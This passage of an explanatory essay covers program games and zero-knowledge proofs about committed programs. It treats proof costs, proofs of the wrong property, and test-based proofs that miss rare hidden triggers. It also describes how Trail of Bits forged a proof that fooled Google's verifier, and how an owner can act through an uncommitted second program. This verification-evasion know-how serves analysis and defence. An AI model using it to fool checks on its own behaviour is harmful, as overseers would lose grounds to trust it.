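- Players can reveal their exact information or nothing.
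- They share a trusted source of random numbers.
- The programs really do control both the actions and the disclosures.

Without verifiable disclosure, a deal would also have to give players no reason to misreport their information, which rules out some efficient deals.

Like CliqueBot, the agreed program in this theorem recognises only exact matches. A second theorem replaces it with a version of Oesterheld's grounded program that runs the others' programs to see whether they disclose and cooperate. If the program cooperates unconditionally with probability ε and the highest possible payoff is u, no player can gain more than u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by deviating. For u = 5, this bound is about 0.10 when ε = 0.01 and 1.17 when ε = 0.1.

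With a zero-knowledge proof, country 2 could show that the data it has committed to describe a strong army, without revealing the weak point. Someone would still have to vouch that the data describe a real army.

### What the proofs cost

Proving that an action came from a committed program is already practical for many programs. The proof covers a statement of the form "I executed this program on this input and obtained this output". According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), anyone can check the proof in milliseconds, even if the original computation took hours. Producing the proof takes much more work than checking it because the proof has to cover every step of the computation. Simple cases need little computation, and Canetti and colleagues say their pricing examples could run on a smartwatch.

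Proving that a program behaves well on every possible run is harder. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents two systems that prove this about a secret program. One works only on programs made of simple linear rules. For a protocol that opens network connections, this system took about a minute to produce a proof and ten seconds to check it, whether the model had 32 possible states or 32,768. A larger example, a protocol that assigns network addresses, took about 20 minutes to prove and two to check.

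The other system accepts any finite list of states and transitions. It handled about 780 states in a little over a minute, but ran out of memory at about 6,200. Neither system could handle a program like Reciprocator, which has to run whatever code its opponent submits. Reciprocator's owner would need a hand-written mathematical proof and a general method for proving in zero knowledge that such a proof exists.

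### Asking for the right property

A valid proof about a program can still mislead someone who asked for proof of the wrong property. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and accepts proof that a hidden object can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, but the object is an elephant. Similarly, proof that a program cooperates in one program game does not show whether it will report the opponent's offers to a competitor.

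The exact wording of the proved claim matters too. In March 2026, Google researchers and their co-authors announced that they had found a quantum attack that needs fewer resources to break the cryptography protecting many cryptocurrencies. They kept the quantum circuit secret and published zero-knowledge proofs about it in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). One proof is for the claim that the circuit needs at most 1,175 qubits, the memory units of a quantum computer, and gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs derived from a hash of the circuit.

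That is strong evidence against frequent errors. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have only about a 0.01% chance of passing. But one that failed on one in a million would pass 99% of the time, so a proof like this would not protect against a hidden trigger.

Errors in the checking program can also make the result meaningless. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm forged a proof that appeared to beat Google's. Google's program had skipped some safety checks, presumably to reduce the computation needed for proving. Trail of Bits used malformed instructions to make the program carry out the most resource-intensive type of operation without counting it. The forged proof reported none of these operations, although the circuit used 5,980,691. Google's original verifier accepted it, because the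 cryptography worked as designed and proved only what the faulty program had output. Google has since fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand.

### What the proved fact gives away

The Google circuit didn't stay secret for long. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who devised the improved method, reports that the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits requiring similar resources about two months later. Gidney thinks the main clues were in his team's earlier papers, so he doesn't blame the proofs alone. But he adds that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and that merely knowing one exists can help them find it.

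Berrang and colleagues warn that the property an owner makes public can leak the program more directly. If only one program satisfies that property, anyone can in principle reconstruct the program, however good the cryptography is. They leave open how to choose properties that avoid this.

A player can reveal information by refusing to prove something. Suppose an owner proves that their program never gives in to threats below $10,000, and the opponent asks for the same proof at $20,000. An owner who could prove this usually would, so a refusal suggests the program gives in to some threat between those amounts. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite results in economics showing that, under a range of conditions, players who can prove their private information end up acting as if they had revealed all of it. Zero-knowledge proofs can't prevent this, because the leak comes from which statements the owner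 is willing to prove. The players could avoid it by agreeing on a single statement before anyone knows their own threshold, and refusing all further requests.

### Whether the proved program is the one that acts

A proof about a committed program is of little use if its owner can act through another one. When an action reaches the opponent as data, such as a signed contract or a payment order, the opponent can demand a proof that the committed program produced it. Such proofs do not cover what the owner does elsewhere, so a player could keep every promise inside the game while using a second program to attack the opponent's servers.

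Trusted hardware has the same limit, since a processor can certify the program it runs but not what its owner's other machines are doing. DiGiovanni and Clifton count this among the practical obstacles to program games, because players have to show that the code they share governs their behaviour. The problem is manageable when the game's rules control everything of value, so that no money moves and no contract takes effect without a valid proof. But in the war example, country 1 could still launch its attack by other means.
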